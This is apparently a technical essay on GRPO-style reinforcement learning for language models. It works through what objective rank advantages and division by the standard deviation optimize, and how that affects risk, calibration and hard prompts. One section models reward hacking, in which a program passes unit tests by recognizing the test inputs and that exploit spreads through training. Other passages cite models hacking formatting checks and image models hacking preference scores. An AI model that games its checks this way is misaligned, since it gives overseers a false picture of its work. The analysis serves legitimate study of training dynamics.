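So J₀ = p − p₀, and its gradient is ∇p. The effective objective is the success rate p, whereas GRPO's is the arcsine of √p. If k of the G responses in a group are right, a right response has a linear centred rank of (G − k)/(G − 1) and a wrong one has −k/(G − 1). Each of these equals the response's reward minus the mean reward of the other responses, so ranking right-or-wrong rewards in this way is exactly the same as using the leave-one-out baseline in every group.

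Now let there be three scores, bad, middling and top, with probabilities b, c and t. A response's weight is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, which is −(c + t) for a bad one, b − t for a middling one and b + c for a top one. The expected update is

−(c + t)∇b + (b − t)∇c + (b + c)∇t.

The probabilities sum to one, so ∇c = −∇b − ∇t, and the update simplifies to

−(1 − t)∇b + (1 − b)∇t.

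If b and t are the policy's two weights, the derivative of the update's b-component with respect to t is +1, and the derivative of its t-component with respect to b is −1. These derivatives would be equal if the update were a gradient, so it is not the gradient of any fixed function.

It does still climb something, because it can be rewritten as

(1 − t)² ∇R, with R = (1 − b)/(1 − t).

R is the chance of avoiding the worst score divided by the chance of missing the best one. On a single prompt, small exact steps always raise R, and when two policies are compared, the one with the higher R wins more often. But the multiplier (1 − t)² is not a function of R, so no fixed objective describes how the update weighs one prompt against another.

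With four possible scores, even this partial measure of progress can disappear. Suppose policy A always scores 2, policy B scores 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 1, and policy C scores 3 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1. A beats B and C beats A, each 60% of the time, but B beats C with a win rate of 52%, counting ties as half a win. Because these comparisons form a cycle, no assignment of a single number to each policy can match all three.

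Such a cycle can keep training from converging when luck affects the results of a policy's choices. Suppose a policy chooses among opening moves A, B and C in a task where luck decides the rest. If it follows the exact natural gradient of the win rate, log π(A) + 5 log π(B) + 5 log π(C) stays constant, and the policy circles around a fixed mixture of the moves without settling. This cannot happen if some response always gets the top score, because no other response can beat it.

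### The shape of w and the appetite for risk

Each selection scheme is a mixture of truncation schemes. Integrating by parts gives

J₀(θ) = w(1) + ∫ (−w′(u)) × P(π produces a candidate from the old top fraction u) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. The slope of w at u therefore sets how much the update values reaching the top fraction u. Linear weights value all these thresholds equally, so they reward frequent wins of any size. The utilities of natural evolution strategies have a slope proportional to 1/u in the upper half and zero in the lower half. They chase the upper tail, and they make no distinction between a slightly below-average candidate and a disaster.

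For example, a policy might choose between two responses. The safe one always scores 1. The risky one scores 1.1 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, for a mean of −3.34. Scores can vary by chance like this when the scorer is noisy or when a response sets off events that the model does not control. The theory still applies because, as Ollivier and colleagues show, this chance can be treated as an extra random coordinate of the candidate, one that the policy cannot influence.

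If ρ is the probability of choosing the risky response, the mean score is 1 − 4.34ρ, so its gradient pushes ρ towards 0. For linear ranks, put t = 0.6ρ and b = 0.4ρ into the three-score formula:

0.6(1 − 0.4ρ)∇ρ − 0.4(1 − 0.6ρ)∇ρ = 0.2∇ρ.

The push towards the risky response is the same at every ρ, and training ends with a policy that always gambles. The result would be the same if the bad outcome scored −10 million, because the ranks would not change. Truncation at the median also produces a policy that always gambles. The improvement theorem holds throughout, and the median score rises from 1 to 1.1 while the mean falls from 1 to −3.34.

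Other selection schemes favour different amounts of risk. Suppose the risky response scores 1.1 only 10% of the time. Linear ranking now favours the safe response, which wins nine comparisons out of ten. But if the policy currently picks the risky response half the time, its scores of 1.1 make up exactly the top 5% of all scores, so truncation at 5% still favours it. By contrast, a scheme that only penalizes the bottom 20% of candidates works against even the original gamble, which had a 60% chance of winning.

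Ollivier and colleagues note that in ordinary optimization, rewarding the better half of the candidates is often not selective enough. They cite an optimum of about the top 27% on a simple quadratic function when the population is no larger than the number of dimensions. That advice assumes that a high score is desirable and that a failed candidate wastes only one evaluation. In language-model training, a large negative score may represent harm that the designers wanted the policy to avoid above almost all else, and converting scores to ranks discards that information.

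### Rank advantages in a policy-gradient method

*Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (Goudet, Suire and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to an algorithm modelled on GRPO. "Order" in the title means the order in which a neural policy fills in the variables of a solution, such as a string of 256 bits, not the order of the rewards. The method uses a new random order for each solution, and another for each training pass on it, so that the policy learns dependencies that hold in any order.

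A solution's advantage is 1 − 2k/(G − 1), where k is the number of solutions in its group of G = 10 that scored higher. Goudet and colleagues show that, while the sampling policy stays fixed, this advantage acts in expectation like an ordinary reward that depends only on the solution. Each round is therefore a standard reinforcement-learning problem with a reward specific to that round. They also derive a weighted log-likelihood with a KL penalty towards the previous policy from the IGO update. Replacing the log-likelihood with a probability ratio gives their GRPO-style loss.

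With 10,000 evaluations per run, the method often beat about 500 competing algorithms on the larger test problems, though some competitors were ahead at 1,000 evaluations. Rank advantages can evidently work in policy-gradient training. But the variants in the main comparison all used ranks and differed only in their generation orders, so the comparison does not show how much the ranks contributed.

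Their formula also treats ties differently from IGO. Because k counts only strictly higher scores, tied solutions all receive the best rank in the tie. With right-or-wrong rewards, every right answer would get +1, and a wrong one would get 1 − 2p on average. The expected update would be 2p∇p, which is the gradient of p² instead of p. This tie rule can make training neglect hard prompts, because raising one prompt's success rate from 50% to 51% would count about 34 times as much as raising another's from 1% to 2%.

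### When a reward depends on the group

A response's rank depends on the other responses in its group, and theirs depend on it, so the group mean is no longer a harmless baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of subtracting the mean in such cases, using the form of GRPO that does not divide by σ.

Let own(y) be the reward that a response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total that the other responses in its group can expect when y is among them. Up to a positive factor, the expected update is

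E[ (own(y) + α ext(y)) ∇log π(y) ].

The gradient of the group's average reward has α = 1 because it credits each response with its effect on the others' rewards. Subtracting the group mean gives α = −1/(G − 1). A response then gains credit by lowering the others' rewards, as in a tournament where only relative standing counts.

For ranks, this makes learning possible. The win rates in a group always have the same sum, so ext(y) is a constant minus own(y). With α = 1 the two cancel and the update vanishes, for the same reason that J₀ must use frozen quantiles. With GRPO's α they reinforce each other by a factor of G/(G − 1). Gao, Shi and colleagues also prove that, for groups larger than two, if the reward gives one response what another loses, the update is generally not the gradient of any function. The three-score calculation above is an example.

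The same tournament weakens or cancels rewards meant to benefit the whole group. In a group of two, both responses earn the same bonus for differing from each other, so the bonus cancels when the trainer subtracts the mean and has no effect on the update. In a larger group of G responses, the bonus keeps a fraction (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its proper weight, which is 1/3 for G = 4, 3/7 for G = 8, and always less than one half.

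Gao, Shi and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the distribution of answers that people in a particular country gave to survey questions. The reward favoured common answers but penalized repeats within the group. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. The table gives the squared error against the human distribution on unseen questions.

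| Model | 2 samples per question | 8 samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.491 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO made the model worse than it was before training. On 97% of the test questions, at least 90% of its answers were the same. For a symmetric bonus such as this penalty on repeats, in a group of G samples, a trainer can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 for a group of four. No multiplier works with two samples, because the bonus cancels whatever its size.

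## Dividing by the standard deviation when answers are right or wrong

When rewards are either right or wrong, subtracting only the mean reward makes the success rate p the effective objective. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ, which changes the effective objective to the arcsine of √p.

### The arcsine objective

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards for a prompt with success rate p have mean p and, in a large group, standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore gives a right answer the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). At a success rate of 10%, these advantages are +3 and −1/3, and at 90% they are +1/3 and −3.

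Centring alone gives the expected update ∇p, so dividing by σ gives

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p ),

because the derivative of arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). Averaged over prompts, Dr. GRPO maximizes the mean of p, and GRPO maximizes the mean of 2 arcsin √p. The derivation assumes fresh samples for every step and ignores ratio clipping and the KL penalty.

Statisticians have long used the same transform to stabilize variance. If k of G answers are right, the variance of k/G depends on p, but the variance of 2 arcsin √(k/G) is about 1/G for most values of p. In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) point out this connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

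### Small groups

Davis and Recht also derived the exact objective for a finite group. For one response in a group of G, let s be the number of right answers among the other G − 1. Suppose the response gets the advantage b_s if it is right and a_s if it is wrong. The other responses are independent of this one, so for a given s both values act as constants, and the expected contribution is

b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p.

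Averaging over s gives the multiplier

f(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) · C(G − 1, s) · p^s (1 − p)^(G−1−s), with s from 0 to G − 1,

where C(G − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the G − 1 responses. Since f depends on p alone, every such rule has an exact effective objective at any group size:

(1/G) Σ (b_s − a_s) × P(at least s + 1 of G answers are right).

For GRPO with groups of eight, f is 1.86 at p = 1/2 and approaches 2.65 as p nears 0 or 1. In the large-group limit, f is 2 at p = 1/2 and grows without bound toward those extremes. The difference arises because a group of eight that contains both right and wrong answers can't have a σ below 0.33, and a unanimous group produces no update. With eight samples, GRPO's objective is therefore much closer to the plain success rate p than the arcsine objective is. Implementations usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and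 a larger constant moves the objective even closer to p.

The same calculation gives the objective for other rules. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Rejection sampling, which imitates only right answers, gives log p. If the trainer instead draws a fixed number of answers, G, and skips the prompt when none is right, the multiplier is (1 − (1 − p)^G)/p, which is close to 1/p for larger p but never exceeds G.

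The table shows how much a small gain in p counts at different success rates, relative to the same gain at 50%.

| Update rule | Effective objective | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | between p and the arcsine | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Division by the variance, large groups | log(p/(1 − p)) | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
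| Rejection sampling until success | log p | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

### Choosing the objective first

A designer can also start from an objective and work back to the advantages. In the recipe of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the designer picks a function F, which they call the surrogate reward, and gives each response the advantage

F′(p̂) × (r − p̂),

where p̂ is the fraction of right answers in the group. F(p) = p gives Dr. GRPO, and F(p) = 2 arcsin √p gives GRPO. In small groups the match is only approximate, because p̂ is a noisy estimate of p.

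One useful choice of F is pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is right. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^K, and its derivative is K(1 − p)^(K−1). With K = 8, a small gain in p on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time raises pass@K about 119 times as much as the same gain on a prompt it solves half the time. Further training on the second kind of prompt therefore does little for someone who will check eight attempts and keep one that works.

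The recipe also helps interpret existing heuristics. For example, some trainers multiply GRPO's advantages by 1 − p̂ to emphasize hard prompts, which changes the objective to arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). The added term is the standard deviation of the reward. It peaks at p = 1/2, so it weakens the incentive to improve further on prompts that the model already solves well. Thrampoulidis and colleagues relate this to the training of the language model Kimi 1.5, which sampled prompts in proportion to their failure rates.

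### Easy and hard prompts

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a question-level difficulty bias. This weight applies to each unit of improvement in p and is not the size of the update. Let D be the average of ∇log π over the right answers in a group minus its average over the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update for the prompt is exactly σD, and Dr. GRPO's is exactly σ²D.

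For a given D, an evenly split group therefore produces the longest update with or without the division, but the division makes the relative difference in length between even and uneven groups smaller. A group with seven right answers and one wrong has σ = 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Its update is 66% as long as the even group's with the division and 44% as long without it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the standard deviation of a 7–1 group "tiny" and says that such prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true only of the lone response, whose advantage has size 2.65, compared with 1 for every response in an even group. The average size of the advantages is twice the standard deviation, which is 0.66 in the 7–1 group and 1 in the even one.

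Unanimous groups also limit the bias. The G answers are all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is high for the very easy and very hard prompts that get more weight from the division. Bay and Yearick calculated this effect for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates from 64 attempts per problem by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be unanimous. The table shows the share of the total gradient that comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%.

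| Group size | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Large-group limit | 13.9% | 24.7% |

When every answer in a group fails, other terms in the loss can determine how the model changes. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems that their model could not solve. The policy loss stayed at zero, and the KL penalty, the only term still acting, made the shortest responses much shorter.

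Over a whole run, the extra weight can help hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a separate one-parameter policy, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. If both rules used the same learning rate, part of that gap comes from larger steps overall, because σ never exceeds 1/2 and σD is therefore at least twice as long as σ²D.

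The original Dr. GRPO experiment says little about the division in real language models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH problems. Rewards and response lengths rose together under both at first, but GRPO's responses kept lengthening after its reward gains slowed, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Since Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, the experiment can't isolate the effect of σ. Shorter wrong answers are what the paper predicts from the length term alone. (Fatemi and colleagues dispute that prediction's reasoning, on the grounds that a longer response also adds more terms to the sum being divided.)

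### Where training settles under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the division can also change where training ends up. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealized GRPO that works in rounds. Each round fixes the advantages using the previous policy, then finds the policy that maximizes the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(A/β), where A is the response's advantage, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Right and wrong answers differ in advantage by 1/σ, so the odds of success become

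p_new/(1 − p_new) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) × exp( 1/(βσ) ).

Without the division, the advantages differ by 1 and the last factor is exp(1/β). Both factors exceed 1, so the success rate can only settle above the reference model's. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 1, the success rate without the division goes to 23% and stays there. With the division, it jumps to 76%, falls back to 53% and settles at 45%.

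Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with the division and β = 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rates on some prompts rose quickly to 100%, while others oscillated. On prompts that the model never solved at the start, the success rates barely changed, as the formula predicts. The experiment included no run without the division, so it supports the predicted pattern but does not measure the division's benefit.

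### The division as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to choose the step size. Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the curvature is low, meaning that the gradient changes slowly. For a simplified policy with one right answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most a constant times p(1 − p), so it is low for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. Over the whole length of a GRPO step, they prove a bound proportional to σ, so they divide by σ rather than by the variance, p(1 − p).

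They then compare convergence guarantees, assuming exact gradients and no interference between prompts. GRPO's guarantee is C times the guarantee without division, where C is 2.5 times the average σ over prompts and steps. GRPO therefore has the better guarantee when C is below 1, which means an average σ below 0.4. If every prompt's success rate stayed at 50%, C would be 1.25 and the guarantee would be better without division. But most training sets contain many prompts with success rates near 0% or 100%, where σ is small, and in the paper's GSM8K runs C ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones.

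These guarantees are upper bounds, so a smaller one doesn't prove faster training. C was already below 1 during the first 100 iterations, when the methods performed alike. A comparison that changed only the scaling, and kept the baseline, optimizer and group size of eight the same, is more persuasive evidence. Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 500 iterations with three random seeds, using the learning rate that worked best without the division.

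| Final accuracy (%) | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easier problems | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 95.1 ± 0.6 |
| GSM8K, harder problems | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 84.2 ± 1.5 |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The advantage of dividing by the standard deviation disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Accuracy was 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it. With a harder training set, accuracy on held-out competition problems was about 6 points higher with the division, but that comparison had only one run per method.

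The large gains at the smaller scale are somewhat surprising. In groups of eight answers that include both right and wrong ones, 1/σ ranges only from 2.0 to 3.0, so dividing by σ can change the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of 1.5. Adam largely cancels any factor that all prompts share.

Training can use an adaptive step size without the arcsine objective. Ge and colleagues propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that picks prompts with probability proportional to σ and then divides their updates by σ. The two factors cancel in expectation, so the average update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. In practice the trainer must estimate each prompt's σ from earlier groups, so the cancellation is imperfect. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% on the 7-billion-parameter model's training problems. Most of its gain probably came from drawing fewer samples for prompts that were already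 solved.

### When the choice of objective matters

Davis and Recht's shared-optimum argument implies that if a model can succeed on every prompt, an increasing transform affects only how quickly training gets there and which prompts improve first. This can fail if the transform isn't increasing. For example, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that adding a large enough entropy bonus to the arcsine objective moves its optimum below p = 1.

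The argument fails when a model has too little capacity to improve on one prompt without getting worse on another. Suppose a small model can't tell two kinds of question apart, and uses method A with probability x and method B otherwise. Method A always solves the first kind, which makes up 20% of prompts. Method B solves each question of the second kind with probability 1/2. Neither method ever solves the other kind. The success rates are then x on the first kind and (1 − x)/2 on the second.

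The plain objective, 0.2x + 0.4(1 − x), is highest at x = 0. The model gives up on the first kind and averages 40%. For the arcsine objective, setting the derivative to zero gives

0.2/√(x(1 − x)) = 0.8/√((1 − x)(1 + x)),

so 1 + x = 16x and x = 1/15. The model now solves 6.7% of the first kind, and its average falls to 38.7%. The logarithm gives x = 1/5 and an average of 36%. Which of these is best depends on how much the designer values some success on every kind of question.

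Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start of training but became more strongly coupled as it went on. The assumption of no interference is therefore most accurate early in a run. Real runs also stop before reaching any optimum, so the order in which prompts improve affects the final model even when their gradients don't conflict.

### A verifier that can be fooled

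If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, p becomes the pass rate. The formulas still hold, but the update reinforces any response that passes. Suppose that one of eight programs passes its unit tests by recognizing the test inputs, and the other seven fail without using this exploit. The exploit's advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. Each failed program gets −0.38 with the division and −0.125 without it, so the division changes the exploit's weight relative to other prompts but not the proportions within the group. A passing response in an evenly split group gets 1 with the division and 0.5 without it, so the exploit's advantage is 2.65 times as large as that response's with the division and 1.75 times as large without it.

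A successful exploit and a right answer both score 1, so the pressure towards exploits is strongest on prompts that the model can't otherwise solve. A pass on those prompts is also the least likely to be genuine. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers. On a prompt that the model truly solves half the time, 98% of passes are genuine. On a second prompt that it truly solves 1% of the time, the pass rate is 2.98% and only about a third of passes are genuine. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a gain in the second prompt's pass rate 2.9 times the weight of an equal gain in the first's in the large-group limit, and 1.4 times the weight in groups of eight.

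Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the penalty for a right answer that the verifier mistakenly rejects. If seven right answers pass and the verifier rejects an eighth because of its formatting, the rejected answer's advantage is −2.65 with the division and −0.875 without it.

A policy with only two actions, an honest attempt that always fails and an exploit that always passes, shows how quickly an exploit can spread. A single weight θ sets the exploit's probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so dp/dθ = p(1 − p). If θ follows the expected update, it rises at the rate p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it, in the large-group limit. Multiplying each rate by dp/dθ gives

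- without division: dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²
- with division: dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^(3/2).

By integration, the exploit takes 108 units of time to rise from p = 1% to p = 50% without the division and about 20 with it. Part of this difference comes from longer steps overall, which a smaller learning rate would undo. If the step sizes are matched at p = 1/2, the exploit takes 39 units with the division, a little more than a third of 108. With groups of eight, the matched time is about 81 units, because the division raises the weight on rare passes only a little. A rare honest solution would spread just as fast as the exploit, since it gets the same scores.

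The calculation uses average updates, but a real run depends on sampling. When the exploit has a probability of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain it, so it may go unreinforced for a long time and then become more likely in jumps. Larger groups contain it more often and also increase the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. With 64 responses, as in *DeepSeekMath*, 47% of groups would contain the exploit, and a gain in pass rate at 1% would count 3.4 times as much as an equal gain at 50%, compared with 1.4 times in groups of eight.

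Models do exploit automatic checks in practice. Mroueh cites experiments by Lambert and colleagues in which models hacked verifiable constraints, such as formatting rules, when the KL penalty was weak. The 2026 version of Mroueh's paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds an analysis of how noisy feedback can hurt learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the KL penalty, arguing that a rule-based verifier stays accurate however far the policy moves, but that reasoning does not hold for a verifier with exploitable flaws. Without a penalty, the two-action policy keeps moving towards the exploit under either rule, and the division changes only how soon it gets there.

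## Dividing by the standard deviation when scores are graded

With right-or-wrong rewards, the success rate p determines the standard deviation, so GRPO still has an effective objective, the arcsine of √p. With graded scores, the mean does not determine the standard deviation. For example, a policy that always scores 1 and a policy that scores 0 or 2 with equal probability both average 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 1.

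### A weight on each prompt instead of an objective

In a large group, the expected update for one prompt is ∇m/σ, where m is the mean score. It is the gradient of a fixed function only if σ depends on m alone. Take a prompt on which responses can score 0, 1 or 2, and let b and t be the probabilities of the bottom and top scores. Then

m = 1 + t − b and σ² = b + t − (t − b)².

Raising b and t by the same amount leaves m unchanged but increases σ, so the condition fails. A closed loop confirms this, because a gradient would integrate to zero around it. The loop raises the mean from 1 to 1.1 with b + t fixed at 0.2, increases b + t to 0.8 at constant mean, lowers the mean back to 1, and then returns b + t to 0.2. Only the steps that change the mean contribute to the integral of the update. The rise contributes arcsin(0.1/√0.2) = 0.226 and the fall contributes −arcsin(0.1/√0.8) = −0.112, so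 the total is not zero.

With graded scores, GRPO has no fixed objective and is most simply described as giving each prompt a weight of 1/σ, which changes as the policy changes. A rise of 0.01 in the mean score counts 100 times as much on a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.002 as on one with a standard deviation of 0.2. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, derives the same weight and warns that it can distort training when the scale of the rewards encodes priorities. Suppose the reward drops by 5 for a collision and by 0.05 for a jerky turn. If half the sampled trajectories collide in one scene and half are jerky in another, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both scenes, and training pushes the planner to avoid jerky turns as strongly as collisions.

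In a small group, dividing by σ can also change the direction of the update for a single prompt, because σ then depends on which responses are sampled. Gao, Shi and colleagues point out that with two responses, only the sign of the score difference affects the update. GRPO then makes the same update as linear ranks and has the same risk preference.

### Differences that are only noise

Without the exploit, the seven honest responses in the example group have a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The table compares them with a group in which every gap between scores is a hundred times smaller.

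| Response | Score | Centred | Divided by σ | Score in tight group | Centred | Divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.3 | +0.3 | +1.5 | 1.003 | +0.003 | +1.5 |
| Third best | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 1.001 | +0.001 | +0.5 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.997 | −0.003 | −1.5 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the original group and the tight group the same advantages, even though the size of a score gap often has a meaning. Many reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a score gap of d means that people prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The gap between the best and worst responses is 0.6 in the original group, which corresponds to a 65% probability that people prefer the best one. In the tight group, the gap is 0.006 and the probability is 50.15%.

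Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse how dividing by the standard deviation affects scores that contain errors in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They write each score as f + ε, where f is the response's true utility and ε is noise with variance τ². The variance of a group's scores is then about Var(f) + τ². After the division, every group has a variance of 1, of which noise makes up the share τ²/(Var(f) + τ²). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for 1% of the variance when the true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, and for 99% when they have one of 0.002. The division gives both groups advantages of the same typical size, whereas without it the advantages in the second group would be about a tenth as large as those in the first.

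A reward model is normally a fixed network, so it makes the same error every time it scores the same text, and it tends to make similar errors on similar texts. Errors drawn independently for each sample would largely cancel over many steps and mainly slow training, but these repeated errors can add up. Suppose the model slightly overrates bulleted lists. When all the responses to a prompt are equally good, the lists account for most of the remaining difference in score, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of ordinary size. The problem can grow during a run, because standardized advantages stay the same size as the policy's responses become more alike.

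Li and colleagues tested dividing by the standard deviation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 10,000 prompts from real users, with eight responses per prompt and a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. They tried three rewards. The first was the quality score alone, and the other two multiplied that score by a measure of either how many of a response's four-word phrases were unique in its group or how many of the other responses differed from it in meaning. The win rates in the table come from two benchmarks on which GPT-4o judged the responses, and the last column counts distinct answers on a test of variety.

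| Reward | Division by σ | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard creative writing (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality | no | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × unique phrases | yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × unique phrases | no | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × distinct meaning | yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × distinct meaning | no | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

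Dropping the division improved eight of the nine results. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards it made little difference, as the noise explanation predicts. The error margins on Arena-Hard are ±3 to 4 points, so the consistency of the pattern is more convincing than any single gain. The experiment varied the division but not the amount of noise, so it supports the noise explanation only indirectly.

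Centring alone protects against flat groups, and a bound in *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows how. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of a prompt's update is at most the root-mean-square advantage times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y). For centred scores the root-mean-square advantage is σ, so

length of update ≤ σ × C,

where C does not depend on the scores. A group with almost no spread can therefore barely move the weights. Dividing the advantages by σ turns the bound into C, which allows a flat group as long a step as any other.

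### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images generated from the same prompt. Dividing by the resulting small σ turns a negligible score gap into a large advantage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and blame it for reward hacking.

They trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image model, with groups of eight images per prompt. When the reward came from HPSv2, a model of human preferences between images, the score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark more gradually. The explanation predicts the earlier collapse with HPSv2, because its scores were more tightly clustered, but two reward models can differ in many other ways.

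Training on HPSv2 lowered the model's score on a benchmark of how well images match their prompts from 61.3 to 58.8. But three automatic measures of image quality not used in training all rose slightly, so the evidence for oversaturation is mainly the pictures themselves.

To fix this, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats in pairwise comparisons made by a second model. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new model, they also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores. This substantially reduced the dark drift and raised the benchmark result from 63.6 to 64.3. The full method reached 69.5.

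This control casts doubt on the explanation it was meant to support. Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, now of the win rates. If eight images have eight different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the resulting advantages always run from −1.53 to +1.53. A group of nearly identical images therefore still gets advantages as large as any other group's. For the seven honest responses above, whose scores are evenly spaced, win rates would give the same advantages as the scores did, in both the original group and the tight one. The improvement must come from something else that win rates change, such as how the advantages are distributed within a group when one score lies far from the rest. The published comparison does not include a run where scores are centred but not divided by the standard deviation, which would test the illusory advantage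 directly.

### How the division can move the optimum

In a large group, ∇m/σ still points towards a higher mean score for that prompt, even if noise makes the scores unreliable. This is no longer guaranteed when a single random event affects the scores of the whole group.

Forecasting is the clearest example. A model states the probability that an event will happen, and the trainer scores the forecast once the outcome is known. A common choice is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster maximizes its expected score by stating the true probability. But all the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, so σ can depend on whether the event happens.

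Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a group consists of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Outcome | Probability | Score of 0.7 | Score of 0.9 | Lead of 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.251 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −2.303 | −1.099 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.765 | −0.154 | +0.4 |

The accurate forecast has the better average score because the overconfident one scores much worse in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of that difference. Training then makes 0.9 more likely because it scores higher 70% of the time. For the same reason, training would then favor 0.99 over 0.9.

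Larger groups do not solve the problem. Let the true probability be p, and let the forecasts in a large group cluster around some value q with a small spread s. If the event happens, the score rises with the forecast at a rate of 1/q, so the standard deviation of the scores is σ₁ = s/q. If it doesn't happen, the score falls at a rate of 1/(1 − q), and the standard deviation is σ₀ = s/(1 − q). A forecast that lies δ above the average then has the expected advantage

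- without division: δ × ( p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) )
- with division: (δ/s) × (2p − 1).

Without the division, the push is zero at q = p, where the forecasts are correct. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push independent of q, so whenever p exceeds one half, the push is upward until forecasts reach the highest value the format allows.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered this effect and traced it to the weights 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀. In the clustered case, the weight when the event doesn't happen is (1 − q)/q times the weight when it does. This ratio is 0.43 when the forecasts are near 0.7 and 0.11 when they are near 0.9, so the penalty for overconfidence weakens as overconfidence grows. In simulations, they found a similar bias with the Brier score, which penalizes squared error, and they conjectured that it extends to other scores that reward honest forecasts.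 The calculation above supports this conjecture, at least for clustered forecasts, because the slopes of the score cancel. Any smooth score that rises with the forecast when the event happens and falls when it doesn't therefore gives the same result.

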